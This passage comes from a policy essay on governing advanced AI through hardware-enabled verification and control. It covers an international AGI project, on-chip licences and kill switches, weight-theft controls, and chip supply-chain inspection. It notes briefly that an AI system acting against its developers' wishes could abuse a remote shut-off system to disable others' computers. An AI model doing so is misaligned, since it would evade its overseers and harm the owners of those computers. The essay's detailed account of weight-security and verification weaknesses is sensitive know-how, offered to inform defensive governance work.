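That is just over two-thirds, as it would be at the start, before the project had sold any of the 23%. Only the requirement for six founders would then stop the United States from making major decisions alone, and the draft treaty in the appendix omits it. Since major decisions include amending the treaty, the omission could undo most of the other protections. It is probably a drafting error, because Forethought wants real limits on American power over the most important decisions.

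The shut-off switches matter because encryption cannot protect weights already loaded on chips. If American forces took over a data centre while it was running the model, the other founders would have to shut it down before anyone copied the weights or disabled the switch. Good security could make that shutdown harder. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends cutting a national project's data centres off from outside networks, which would rule out remote shutdown. Under that arrangement, even the president would have to send the order through a designated person inside the project. A foreign founder would need someone it trusted in the United States to carry out the shutdown.

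Giving every founder a switch would also let New Zealand halt the whole project. According to the forum version, the United States might not accept this. It describes a milder alternative in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own, so the others could no longer stop the American chips.

### Would the United States agree?

Forethought thinks the United States might join to share costs, recruit foreign researchers and secure its chip supply. The other founders could also threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines. The argument is stronger for a government that believes AGI is close, which Forethought considers less likely.

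The original Intelsat is some evidence that a dominant country will share control. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, but fourteen types of important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the European members could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. New agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%.

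Satellites, however, could not help one member overpower the rest. The AGI treaty would also be temporary, with a permanent agreement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By the time that agreement was negotiated, the United States might have AGI and much less reason to repeat the concession it made in 1973.

The plan's author calls it work in progress, does not intend to pursue it and expects many of the details to be wrong. The author tentatively favours an international project, but worries that it could be bureaucratic, make poor decisions and concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. In the forum version, the author says these doubts have grown, partly because commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems behave as intended. The author also admits that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population.

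### Sharing a model without handing it over

Countries outside the founding group would get cheap but restricted online access to the project's models, which the project could presumably cut off. Controlled deployment would give them a more secure form of access. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* uses the term for letting a model run only on particular approved devices, with agreed safeguards in place. With flexHEGs it would work roughly as follows:

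1. The guarantee processor beside the developer's chip encrypts the weights before they leave the device.
2. The encryption allows only specific other flexHEGs, which can attest to the rules they enforce, to decrypt the weights.
3. A receiving device decrypts the weights inside its sealed enclosure and runs the model with the safeguards on.
4. The recipient sees the model's answers but not its weights, and the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers.

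Aarne and Petrie describe the result as a logical wall around a group of trusted devices. A model could not be taken outside the wall for unapproved use or further training. A state could use the wall to show that its civilian models ran only in known civilian data centres and not in secret military systems. Inside a country, the wall could stop a leader from moving a model to a private cluster, unless the leader could add that cluster to the list of approved devices.

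Every enclosure that holds the weights has to be secure, because a breach of just one could release a complete copy. An inspector counting chips, by contrast, can miss a few without much effect on the total. Each extra recipient adds more enclosures to attack. A recipient could also use the model's answers to train its own model (distillation), and private access would make this hard to notice.

Most existing chips cannot support the full arrangement. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a partial substitute called DistilLock, which keeps a company's model in a protected part of a customer's device while the customer trains another model on its answers. To save time, DistilLock disguises the weights and sends most of the heavy calculation to an ordinary GPU. According to the same paper, a sealed environment would need protection against cloning to prevent covert copies when it moves to new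 hardware.

Controlled deployment makes sharing safer but does not force anyone to share. If the leader's chips had to block a new model until a rival had a copy, they would need a signed receipt, because they cannot monitor the rival's data centre. If the rival had to sign, it could accept the copy but withhold its signature to keep the leader's model switched off. If the leader could sign instead, it could falsely confirm that the rival had the copy.

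This is why Aarne and Petrie's sharing rule would need something like an escrow agent. The agent could receive the encrypted model, check that it was the right one and then allow the leader's chips to start. Both sides would have to trust the agent not to favour the other, and an agent that could read the weights would be a target for thieves. *Resourced Authority* (2026) makes a similar point about whoever holds the signing key for operating licences.

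### What AI companies do now

Companies already divide access to weights, but among their own employees. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stricter protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). According to Anthropic's report on these measures, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights.

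Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* lists this among more than 100 controls. A less common one limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a large file, the limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. At 10 megabytes per second, for example, a one-terabyte model would take about 28 hours to copy out. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and hoped to tighten them until undetected theft became very difficult.

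RAND ranks protection for model weights on five levels. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL4 should stop the more routine operations of the most capable states, and SL5 should stop those states' highest-priority operations. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard aimed lower than SL4, at criminals, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights.

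A company's own controls also depend on whoever hosts its models. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are no more secure than the cloud provider's systems, and that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to protect its weights from corporate spies at the companies hosting them. Anthropic says in its report that it requires outside partners to have equivalent protections, including approval controls and defences against insiders, but this requirement is weaker evidence of security than an inspection.

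### Thieves and the people in charge

These controls are all designed mainly to stop theft. The ASL-3 standard explicitly excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covered. Anthropic defined them as people who have access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The two-person rule still makes it harder for them to act alone.

A chief executive is even better placed to get around a two-person check, because both people work for the company and the executive can pressure them, replace them or order a change to the software that asks for approval. Founding governments that each held a share of a key would be harder to overrule, because nobody could dismiss another country's government. But refusing to use their shares would protect only weights that the executive's machines had not already decrypted.

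Better protection against theft can strengthen the leadership's control, because it usually means fewer people have access and might notice misuse and object. A company could reach SL5 and still let its chief executive use an unreleased model in secret.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a stronger internal check for a project run by the American government. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve a model by a supermajority before staff could use it, and again before the model got access to more systems or data. Junior technical staff could stop a training run immediately, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. This would restrain the project's managers as long as they obeyed the board, but the encryption would not enforce the board's decisions.

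According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy recommends that the industry protect weights against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to SL4. To meet that standard, a company would need to give control of the approval system and the machines that run the model to someone the chief executive could not overrule. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary, so its leadership can still change it.

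## Could the checking system itself concentrate power?

A mechanism that takes some control of AI away from a chief executive gives it to someone else. The new holder might be a government that issues chip licences, a state with a veto over the chips' rules, or a company whose hardware everyone has to trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which proposes such a system, acknowledges that whoever sets the rules can "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the devices.

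A large part of the danger is how easy it would be to refuse to renew a licence. A government can already seize a data centre on its own territory or have the electricity cut off, but it needs people to carry out the order, and everyone who relies on the building will notice. Refusing a renewal would require almost nobody, and it could single out one owner and reach chips in other countries. Davidson and colleagues have a similar worry about automated armies, which remove the people who might refuse an order.

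Sastry and colleagues warn that centralised power has often entrenched inequality, suppressed dissent and led to poor economic decisions. In 2024 they described control over computation as fairly widely distributed, which would make a central authority a clear step backwards. That description may fit computing in general, but five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. A regulator above these companies could restrain them or give a government command of all five at once.

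### Switching off an opponent

Aarne and Petrie separate rules that bind every user equally from discretionary enforcement, which lets an authority restrict particular users' chips more or less at will. Operating licences, the expiring permissions that chips would need to keep running, are discretionary. In one version, the government of the country where a chip operates would issue its licence. This would help against smuggling. If a state reported that some chips had gone missing, refusing to license them would also reassure other states that nobody was secretly using them. But Aarne and Petrie accept that the government would gain substantially more power over individual users and could abuse it.

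In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra expects powers over AI chips to spread beyond their original purpose, just as police can adopt facial recognition to find missing children and then use it for mass surveillance. A government that favoured certain companies might even use these powers to interfere with their competitors' ordinary work. Nobody yet runs a licensing system for AI chips on this scale, so the evidence for this warning comes from other technologies.

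Licences would cause more friction abroad, because the most advanced chips all depend on American technology. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, imagines an Indian company that resells its Nvidia chips to a Chinese firm. Washington could make the chips useless by refusing new licences, but other foreign customers would then fear the same treatment. Castro points out that American officials have themselves raised concerns that China could remotely disable cars and port cranes in the United States. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a similar warning from the researcher Lennart Heim that a remote off-switch could deter even American allies.

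Ansari considers such conflicts structural, meaning that better engineering alone cannot resolve them. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with the consent of the states concerned and cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

CNAS, which proposed chip licences in 2024, suggested that countries would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge AI chips had the mechanism, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). If only American chips had it, China would have even more reason to build its own chips. The switch would then work best against countries with no other supplier, which are also the least able to threaten others.

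Aarne and Petrie propose letting any one of several major states license a chip. This would protect the Indian company reasonably well, since it could turn to another government if Washington refused. It would give an opposition group or an unpopular company less protection from its own government, which could outlaw foreign licences or send police to the data centre. Ansari notes that no detailed design for sharing such authority among governments has yet been used, and rates multi-party cryptographic control as speculative.

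A location lock would be harder to abuse in some cases. Chips would run only within a certain distance of an authorised server, so whoever owned the servers could decide where chips worked but could not pick out individual devices. However, large developers often fill whole buildings with their chips, and the location of such a building would be enough to identify the chips' owner.

Other proposed safeguards are institutional. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends a tamper-evident public record of every licence and shut-off, open to independent audit. Civil-society groups would have seats in the oversight body and could challenge its decisions. A chip that missed a compliance check would lose some of its capabilities at first instead of stopping, which would give its owner time to appeal. Sastry and colleagues add judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and internal inspectors, preferably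 written into law. These are familiar ways to restrain a regulator, but they work only about as well as the country's courts, and a leader who already controlled the courts could ignore them.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* also suggests sunset clauses, under which the rules lapse unless lawmakers renew them. The regulator therefore loses its power if lawmakers do nothing, whereas a user's chip stops working if the issuer doesn't renew its licence.

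### Vetoes and the one-sided failure

A state whose signature is needed for every change to the chips' rules can demand concessions. Whether this concentrates power depends on which state makes the demands. Aarne and Petrie note that some people would welcome pressure for a fairer distribution of benefits or more safety. But a leading state could use its veto to block a restriction on itself.

Vetoes become most dangerous when one state has secretly escaped the rules. Aarne and Petrie call the result a catastrophic one-sided failure. It would unfold roughly as follows:

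1. Several states agree that their AI chips will enforce a common set of rules, and that nobody can change the rules without every state's signature.
2. One state secretly finds a flaw that lets it free a very large number of its own chips quickly.
3. It begins work that the rules prohibit, while every other state's chips still refuse to do the same.
4. The others find out and try to loosen the rules so that they can catch up.
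5. The first state withholds its signature, so the old rules stay in force for everyone else.

The agreement would then protect the state that broke it. The others could try to hack their own chips or make new ones without the restrictions, but both would take time. If the current rules expired in the meantime, their chips might stop working altogether.

A software flaw would be much worse than a physical weakness, because exploiting a physical weakness would mean opening thousands of devices one at a time, which is slow. Aarne and Petrie cannot rule out a software flaw, and they think the mere possibility of one could make rule-enforcing chips unacceptable to many important states.

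Their own model of the race gives a rough idea of which states those would be. In their example, winning is worth 1.5, cooperation is worth 1, and an open race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Suppose a state that escapes the rules has a 90% chance of winning the race that follows. A state still bound by the rules then expects only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.14. If r is the chance that a rival escapes, and the state ignores the chance of escaping itself, joining is worthwhile when:

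(1 − r) × 1 + r × 0.14 > value of an open race

A state with an even chance of winning an open race would value the race at 0.675, so it would join the agreement unless r was above about 38%. A state already ahead, with a 70% chance of winning, would value the race at 0.945 and join only if r was below about 6%. The 90% is an assumption, but the difference between the two states does not depend much on it. The leader has the least to gain from an agreement, so even a small risk of a one-sided failure could keep it out.

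One remedy is majority voting, which would let the other states outvote the cheating state and free themselves. This only works if the cheating state has no veto, but every major state would probably demand one. Rules that can only be loosened would not help by themselves, because someone still has to sign the looser version. They could also make matters worse if a majority voted to exempt only its own members' chips.

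One party can also escape the rules without breaking into anything. Vipra objects that if the United States imposed controls on advanced chips, other countries could not check whether it was also making chips without them. The same could happen inside a country if a government required companies to use restricted chips but exempted its own military data centres on grounds of secrecy. This would make it harder for the companies to concentrate power but easier for the head of state.

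### Trusted vendors and central registers

A checking system has to specify whose chips count as trustworthy. If only one manufacturer's chips qualified, its competitors could not sell to anyone covered by the system. Nvidia already supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, so such a rule could give its strong market position legal protection.

A checking system could concentrate power without anyone intending it. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with a quick, imperfect standard based on existing technology. They also warn that a manufacturer's security features are often so tightly built into its other products that governments would struggle to make competitors copy them. Such a standard would therefore favour the companies that already had these features.

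Vipra is also concerned that licences would let chip designers control how customers use their chips after buying them. Film and software companies have used digital locks in this way, which made it harder for customers to switch providers.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* calls for open standards, so that any manufacturer could build a device that other manufacturers' equipment would recognise. But it would also let companies patent their own versions for a limited period, as drug makers do. Drug patents usually run for 20 years, long enough for many generations of AI chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest a non-profit, open-source design, which would avoid this problem. They mention two existing projects of this kind, OpenTitan and Caliptra, and think governments or charities could easily give these projects more money.

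A central register of compute creates another kind of power, because it would show who had how many chips and, if it included usage reports, how close each developer was to a breakthrough. Sastry and colleagues describe such information as a uniquely attractive target for commercial and state espionage. Officials who left the regulator to work for a developer would also take valuable knowledge with them. If the reports contained technical details, a thief could use them to catch up or get ahead, which might speed up the race the register was meant to slow.

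A remote shut-off system would attract attackers too. Sastry and colleagues worry that criminals, or even an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, could use it to disable other people's computers.

The usual answer is to collect less information. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes hardware that would let developers prove they were following a rule without revealing sensitive details of their work. Sastry and colleagues suggest that, in the best case, the regulator might receive only a yes or no. That could work for a limit on one training run, but it could not replace a chip register, which has to list who owns which chips. Ansari believes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible, so any scheme has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

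### A monopoly created by treaty

An international project that prohibits rival projects is a monopoly, even if many governments own it. Forethought's plan, for example, would ban its members from training frontier models outside the project. Sastry and colleagues warn that such a joint laboratory, sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, would centralise development of the most capable models. It would also waste the market's creativity unless many other people could use and build on those models.

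The safeguards built into chips offer little protection here, since the chips would enforce the ban on competitors. The project would have to rely on the rules in its own constitution, such as how votes and key shares are divided among its founders. These rules would protect the founders from each other more than they would protect anyone else.

Countries outside the founding group would have good reason to object to the checking system. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered GPUs. It warns that poorer countries could end up with checking equipment they can use but have no say over. It proposes that regional bodies, such as the African Union or ASEAN, run the checks in their own areas and settle disputes. This would give those countries some control over the inspections, although they would still depend on others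 for the chips.

### Small users and private work

Most designs do not cover ordinary computers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. When they wrote, renting enough compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost at least $100 million, far more than any individual or university laboratory could afford. However, a few chips can serve a very large number of people, so a government that slowed down one company's data centres would affect everyone who used that company's services.

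Aarne and Petrie would restrict enforcement to specialised AI chips and probably exempt consumer ones, although the best gaming chips are not dramatically less powerful. They would do this mainly because inspectors and intelligence agencies would probably notice a company or state using gaming chips on a large scale, and because nobody could recall the millions already sold. In a footnote, they consider a small tax to steer buyers towards consumer chips with more limited abilities, like those in games consoles. The idea is mild, but it shows how a system for data centres could begin to affect what people can buy for their homes.

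The exemption could also become harder to maintain. Sastry and colleagues warn that consumer chips and data-centre chips may become more difficult to tell apart. If people found ways to do dangerous work on gaming chips, governments would have to accept a growing loophole or extend the controls to private individuals.

Small users would also have the proposed baseline ruleset, which would guarantee them a minimum amount of compute that nobody could take away. Aarne and Petrie would set this minimum at roughly the amount that criminals could get anyway. It would therefore depend on how much compute governments were unable to keep from criminals, and it might be much less than a university or small company needed. Aarne and Petrie consider both the baseline and restrictions on future rules technically challenging.

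Rules that can only be loosened are more feasible, in their view. Such rules would prevent anyone from later adding a shut-off mechanism or requiring the chips to report to a regulator, but they would not protect users from rules that were strict from the start.

Some critics think the approach rests on a misleading comparison with nuclear materials. Uranium is used mainly for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can control the fuel without watching what people do with the electricity. The critics argue that AI chips are more like the electricity, because people use them for almost everything. They see no known way to identify or block only the dangerous computations while leaving nearly all other users free and private. Sastry and colleagues, who make the uranium comparison themselves, also consider it inexact, because a capable model has far more possible uses than enriched uranium.

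The designers concede much of this point, because a chip cannot detect how people will use its results. A company protecting its computers and a criminal trying to break into them may both ask a model to look for the same flaws. A trusted third party could give the chip information about who was asking and why, but that party would then have discretionary power over both.

The objection is strongest against rules about what people may compute. A limit on how much compute one owner controls is easier to defend, because inspectors can count chips and chip-hours without reading anyone's requests. But counting would not reveal other dangers of concentration, such as a model secretly trained to serve one person or group, and checking for those would require inspectors to look more closely at private work.

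### Does verification alone avoid the problem?

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based only on verification would be much less open to abuse, because the chips would have no new ability to restrict anyone. Users would know what they were being asked to prove and could refuse an illegal request. They add that a state intent on surveillance can carry it out fairly easily with existing technology.

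The right to refuse offers less protection than it seems to, because verification works only if refusal has consequences. Aarne and Petrie expect these to include sanctions or an end to chip sales, which the states that control the chip supply would be best able to impose. Within a country, the government that asks for the proof also has considerable influence over whether the request is legal. Governments could therefore still punish refusal, but the punishment would be slower and more visible, and chips a company already had would keep running.

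| Danger | If the chips enforce the rules | If the chips only provide evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A government cuts off an opponent | Quick and cheap, even from abroad | Takes sanctions, police or a power cut |
| A veto holder makes demands | Could leave everyone's chips locked | Could delay changes, but not stop the chips |
| One state secretly escapes the rules | The others remain bound | The others can respond once they find out |
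| Only one vendor's chips count as trusted | Remains | Remains |
| Spies target the central register | Remains | Remains, and the register may hold more |
| An international project bans rivals | Remains | Remains, though the ban is easier to defy |

Verification could be more intrusive than on-chip enforcement. In theory, chips that reliably enforced rules could be sold with little further oversight, whereas chips that only provide evidence need someone to track them and examine the evidence. Aarne and Petrie expect that enforcing chips would also need some tracking in practice, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

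A verification system could also become an enforcement system. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains that a device that can verify a claim can probably also enforce a rule about it. A software update might be enough to make the change. Letting owners decline updates would make this harder, unless the government required them to accept. The hardware could also offer some protection, because owners could break the seal on a verification-only device without destroying the chip. They could then remove a restriction they considered illegitimate, though everyone would know they had done so.

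Aarne and Petrie also argue that purpose-built devices should be compared with what governments would do without them. If AI proves as dangerous as nuclear technology, major governments will impose some form of control anyway, and the United States already restricts chip exports. The devices could make that control more private, more transparent and less dependent on one country. This is a fair argument for verification, but it is less convincing for shut-off powers, because today's methods are hard to use, which gives some protection against overuse.

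Between states, verification alone therefore looks safer, because states have their own chips to respond with. But citizens whose leader is seizing power might learn what was happening and be unable to stop it. A power to shut off chips could stop the leader's, but only if the leader did not control that power. In practice, that might mean giving the deciding key to a foreign government.

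## Who verifies the verifiers?

A regulator who relies on a chip's signed report has to trust the key inside the chip. The manufacturer put the key there, so someone should inspect the factory. The inspectors need a good microscope, a reliable copy of the design and an employer who won't punish them for reporting problems. Each check depends on another device, key holder or inspector that someone else would have to check.

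The published proposals still leave a final step unchecked, but they try to make it one that rivals can all accept. Examining enough chips can build lasting confidence in the hardware, because a chip's circuits stay the same after it leaves the factory. Confidence in an institution is harder to sustain, since an honest one can become dishonest when its staff, its funders or its access to the site it inspects change.

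### Doubts about somebody else's chip

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

The Chinese regulator presented no technical evidence for its accusation, and it may have had another motive, since China wants its companies to buy domestic chips. But Nvidia's denial was weak evidence too, because a guilty company would also have denied the accusation. Neither side could point to an inspection that the other would have accepted.

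Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that such an inspection would have to establish whether the finished chip matches the design the company disclosed and whether that design is free of backdoors. Even a chip that passes might not stay secure, because the designer normally keeps the power to sign new firmware. Baker and colleagues think other parties would need a way to revoke the designer's signing key.

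A designer could also lie about a chip's speed. If it claimed half the true figure, an audit that multiplied the number of chips by their hours of use and claimed speed would find only half of the compute. Inspectors could catch a large lie by comparing the chip with a familiar one, but they would have to scan its circuits layer by layer to get a precise answer.

Publishing a design does not settle whether it contains a backdoor, as Dual_EC_DRBG showed. This American standard, published in 2006, generated the random numbers that computers use to make secret keys. In 2007, cryptographers showed that whoever chose its fixed numbers could have kept a matching secret that made the output predictable. Leaked documents reported in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, had done this. The standards body NIST withdrew its support in 2014, almost seven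 years after the public warning.

Aarne and Petrie describe the sabotage as speculation and mention similar suspicions about DES, an older American encryption standard. DES is a more ambiguous example because the NSA's unexplained changes to the internal tables of DES later turned out to protect against an attack that was not yet publicly known, although its short key did make it weaker. An outsider can't tell whether an unexplained design choice makes a standard weaker or stronger.

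### Three ways to agree on a design

Aarne and Petrie compare three ways for rival states to get security hardware they can all trust: reviewing an existing design, making a new one together, or combining parts from each side.

Reviewing an existing design would be quickest, but commercial security chips are a poor starting point because their makers rush to release new products and buyers can rarely judge how secure the chips are. Open designs are more promising. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for a root of trust, and Nvidia is among the companies that developed Caliptra. Another open project, seL4, is a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. The proof assumes that the processor works correctly, so it does not verify the hardware.

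In a joint design, engineers from each side would have to justify every choice to the others. Anyone who proposed an unusual constant, like those in Dual_EC_DRBG, would have to explain why no other number would work. Aarne and Petrie think this approach may be needed most for the tamper-resistant enclosure. Mathematicians can prove properties of a chip's logic, but the study of physical defences is much less mature.

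States that cannot work together might pair their components. Each bloc would build its own security processor to the same specification, and every output would pass through both. If the outputs differed, the device would lock. A backdoor in one processor could not produce a false certificate by itself. This protects better against false approval than against sabotage, because either bloc could lock the device by making its own processor give a different output. Using three processors and a majority vote would prevent any one maker from locking the device, but any two makers could then collude against the third.

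The part that compares the outputs also needs protection, and both blocs would have to trust its enclosure. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They accept that duplication would cost more, but think the idea would still be workable if, for example, the security overhead rose from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost.

Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this swap to the guarantee processor, because the bloc that made it could hide a flaw in the licensing system and later use that flaw to restrict the other bloc's chips.

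| Approach | Main advantage | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Review an existing design | Quickest to start | The reviewers' ability to recognise a deliberate weakness |
| Design a new one jointly | Someone has to explain every choice | The factory that makes it |
| Pair parts from rival blocs | Neither bloc relies on the other's part alone | The shared enclosure, and the blocs' unwillingness to collude |

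Cankaya thinks researchers should mostly stop trying to build general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rival states both trust. Hidden changes to a chip can be almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya would instead let each side use a processor that only that side needs to trust and have the two processors check each other's results, as in the gateway built around passive optical splitters.

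The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates of what hardware verification between states would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Cankaya's caution about complex chips looks justified, since nobody has built one that hostile states both accept. But Cankaya's approach produces evidence and does not restrict what AI chips can do. States that wanted chips to enforce rules would still need to solve that harder problem.

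### From the design to the finished chip

A sound chip design is no use if the factory makes something else. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed the ways to check a chip from design through manufacture and found that no single technique gives enough protection. According to Cankaya and colleagues' summary of the survey, this finding applies to a highly capable adversary, who could tamper with the chip through bought-in parts of the design, during manufacture or during packaging. No software update could undo such changes after delivery.

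Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose failure would do the most damage. Neutral third parties could do some of the checks, using methods that protect the manufacturers' secrets. This would help rivals who distrust each other's inspectors, if they could agree on which third parties were neutral.

Verification uses different levels of scrutiny mainly because of cost. Ordinary electrical tests are quick and cheap, but they reveal almost nothing about a sophisticated change that leaves the chip's normal behaviour intact. X-ray scans and removing a chip's layers one at a time give strong evidence, but they are too slow and expensive to use on every chip. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes an intermediate step, in which a machine measures each chip's power use and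 sends the unusual ones for closer study.

For the guarantee processor, Aarne and Petrie describe a factory under constant observation:

1. Manufacturing machines would make only the approved design unless an international representative authorised a change.
2. Cameras and a resident observer from each major bloc would watch the work.
3. Chips would go to randomly chosen testing sites, run by someone other than the manufacturer.
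4. Inspectors would examine about one finished device in a thousand much more thoroughly.
5. Each customer would receive a random mixture of devices, so that nobody could arrange to buy a tampered batch.

An attacker would have to defeat several of these steps at once to get a tampered batch through. Collusion would make that easier. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) examines this danger and notes that threats differ by stage, with hidden malicious circuits mostly a risk during design and manufacture.

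The arithmetic is the same as for random checks of a data centre's records. Aarne and Petrie calculate that sampling one device in a thousand would give a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 tampered devices. But they suggest saving money by taking detailed images of only some of the sampled devices, and the last column assumes that inspectors image one in ten.

| Tampered devices | Chance that the sample includes one | Chance that inspectors image one |
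|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Sampling works well against an owner who needs tens of thousands of altered chips to exceed a limit on compute. It offers almost no protection for model weights, which a single bad device could leak.

Inspectors could also lie. An inspector who takes a chip apart and reports a backdoor may have no evidence left to prove it. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of notes on an online forum, discusses whether inspectors could stop halfway and keep the remains as evidence. The manufacturer might then be unable to confirm which chip the remains came from, because a half-destroyed chip can no longer use its secret key to identify itself.

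The same notes suggest mixing some deliberately altered chips into the batch. Their maker would commit to a record of which chips they were before the inspection and reveal it afterward. This would test the inspector as well as the factory. If ten altered chips were planted, an inspector who missed half of all altered chips would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding all ten. But the planted chips would have to resemble the real threat, and a state would probably not reveal its best methods to make the test realistic.

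### Public logs and their witnesses

A chip that passes every inspection can still receive harmful firmware later. Public logs are a possible remedy, and the web already uses them for the certificates that prove a website's identity. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued these certificates, and created false ones for Google and other sites. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that accept certificates from anyone and make any removal detectable.

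Major browsers now reject certificates that are missing from the logs. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. In 2015 Google found through the logs that Symantec, a large security company, had issued a test certificate for google.com without permission.

The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash represents everything. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator only has to supply the hashes on the path from that entry to the top:

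hashes needed ≈ log₂(number of entries)

For a log of a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show a clean one to investigators. Independent witnesses make this harder by checking that each new log extends the old one before signing its top hash. If users require signatures from six of nine witnesses, at least three would have to sign both versions for the deception to work.

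AI chips could apply the same idea by refusing any firmware that did not appear in a witnessed log. This would prevent Nvidia from secretly sending a special version to one customer, and a government from secretly forcing it to. Cankaya considers a related use, in which the devices that record a data centre's traffic would sign a top hash of their records, so that the prover could not drop records on their way to the verifier without leaving a gap.

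Outsiders can tell from a log that a piece of firmware exists, but not whether it is safe. If the company keeps the source code secret, they may see only a hash. Someone also has to check the log's entries. Google had an obvious reason to look for false certificates issued in its name. Reading chip firmware, however, takes rare skills, and a small country might have nobody who can do it.

### Lessons from nuclear inspection

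Arms-control researchers have faced the same problem for decades. An inspector who wants to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead can measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal how to build one. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurement and shows only a green or red light. The host worries that the device will leak the measurement, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged the light.

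Britain and Norway began building such a device together in 2007. Joint design helps with both worries, especially if the two sides make several copies and choose at random which to use and which to take apart. But Cankaya reports that thirty years of research have not produced a mutually trusted electronic system more complex than an extremely simple chip. Researchers at Princeton built an information barrier around a processor from the 1970s, because nobody designing a chip for early home computers would have thought to hide a backdoor for warhead inspections. That processor has about 3,500 transistors, and an H100 has more than 20 million times as many.

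Another approach avoids electronics. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed detectors that record neutrons as visible bubbles. If a genuine warhead should add 300 bubbles to a detector, the host secretly puts in 700 beforehand, so the total should be 1,000. The inspector sees only whether the total is right and learns nothing about the 300. To stop the host from adjusting the detectors to suit a fake, the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the suspect object and which to use on a reference warhead taken to be genuine. The inspector still needs some other reason to believe that the reference warhead is real.

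The AI proposal closest to this work is a data centre that rivals would build and guard together for sensitive checks. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) propose combining such a centre with simple, single-purpose devices in ordinary data centres. They think this could make rules for data-centre AI verifiable within a few years, if governments made a serious effort.

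Ansari argues that AI hardware should aim for the standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which looks for evidence of tampering rather than trying to make it impossible. This is more achievable, but the IAEA has also depended on outside help. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to search for violations of an AI agreement, as they have done for nuclear ones. One of their examples, the secret Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, is a mixed precedent because the bombing came before any IAEA inspector had seen the site.

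Intelligence agencies can also be wrong. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how to investigate an unexplained result before the first dispute arises.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to admit outside evaluators, which provides some early evidence about verification institutions. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, access similar to an employee's. They received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto what METR publishes but can require narrow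 redactions.

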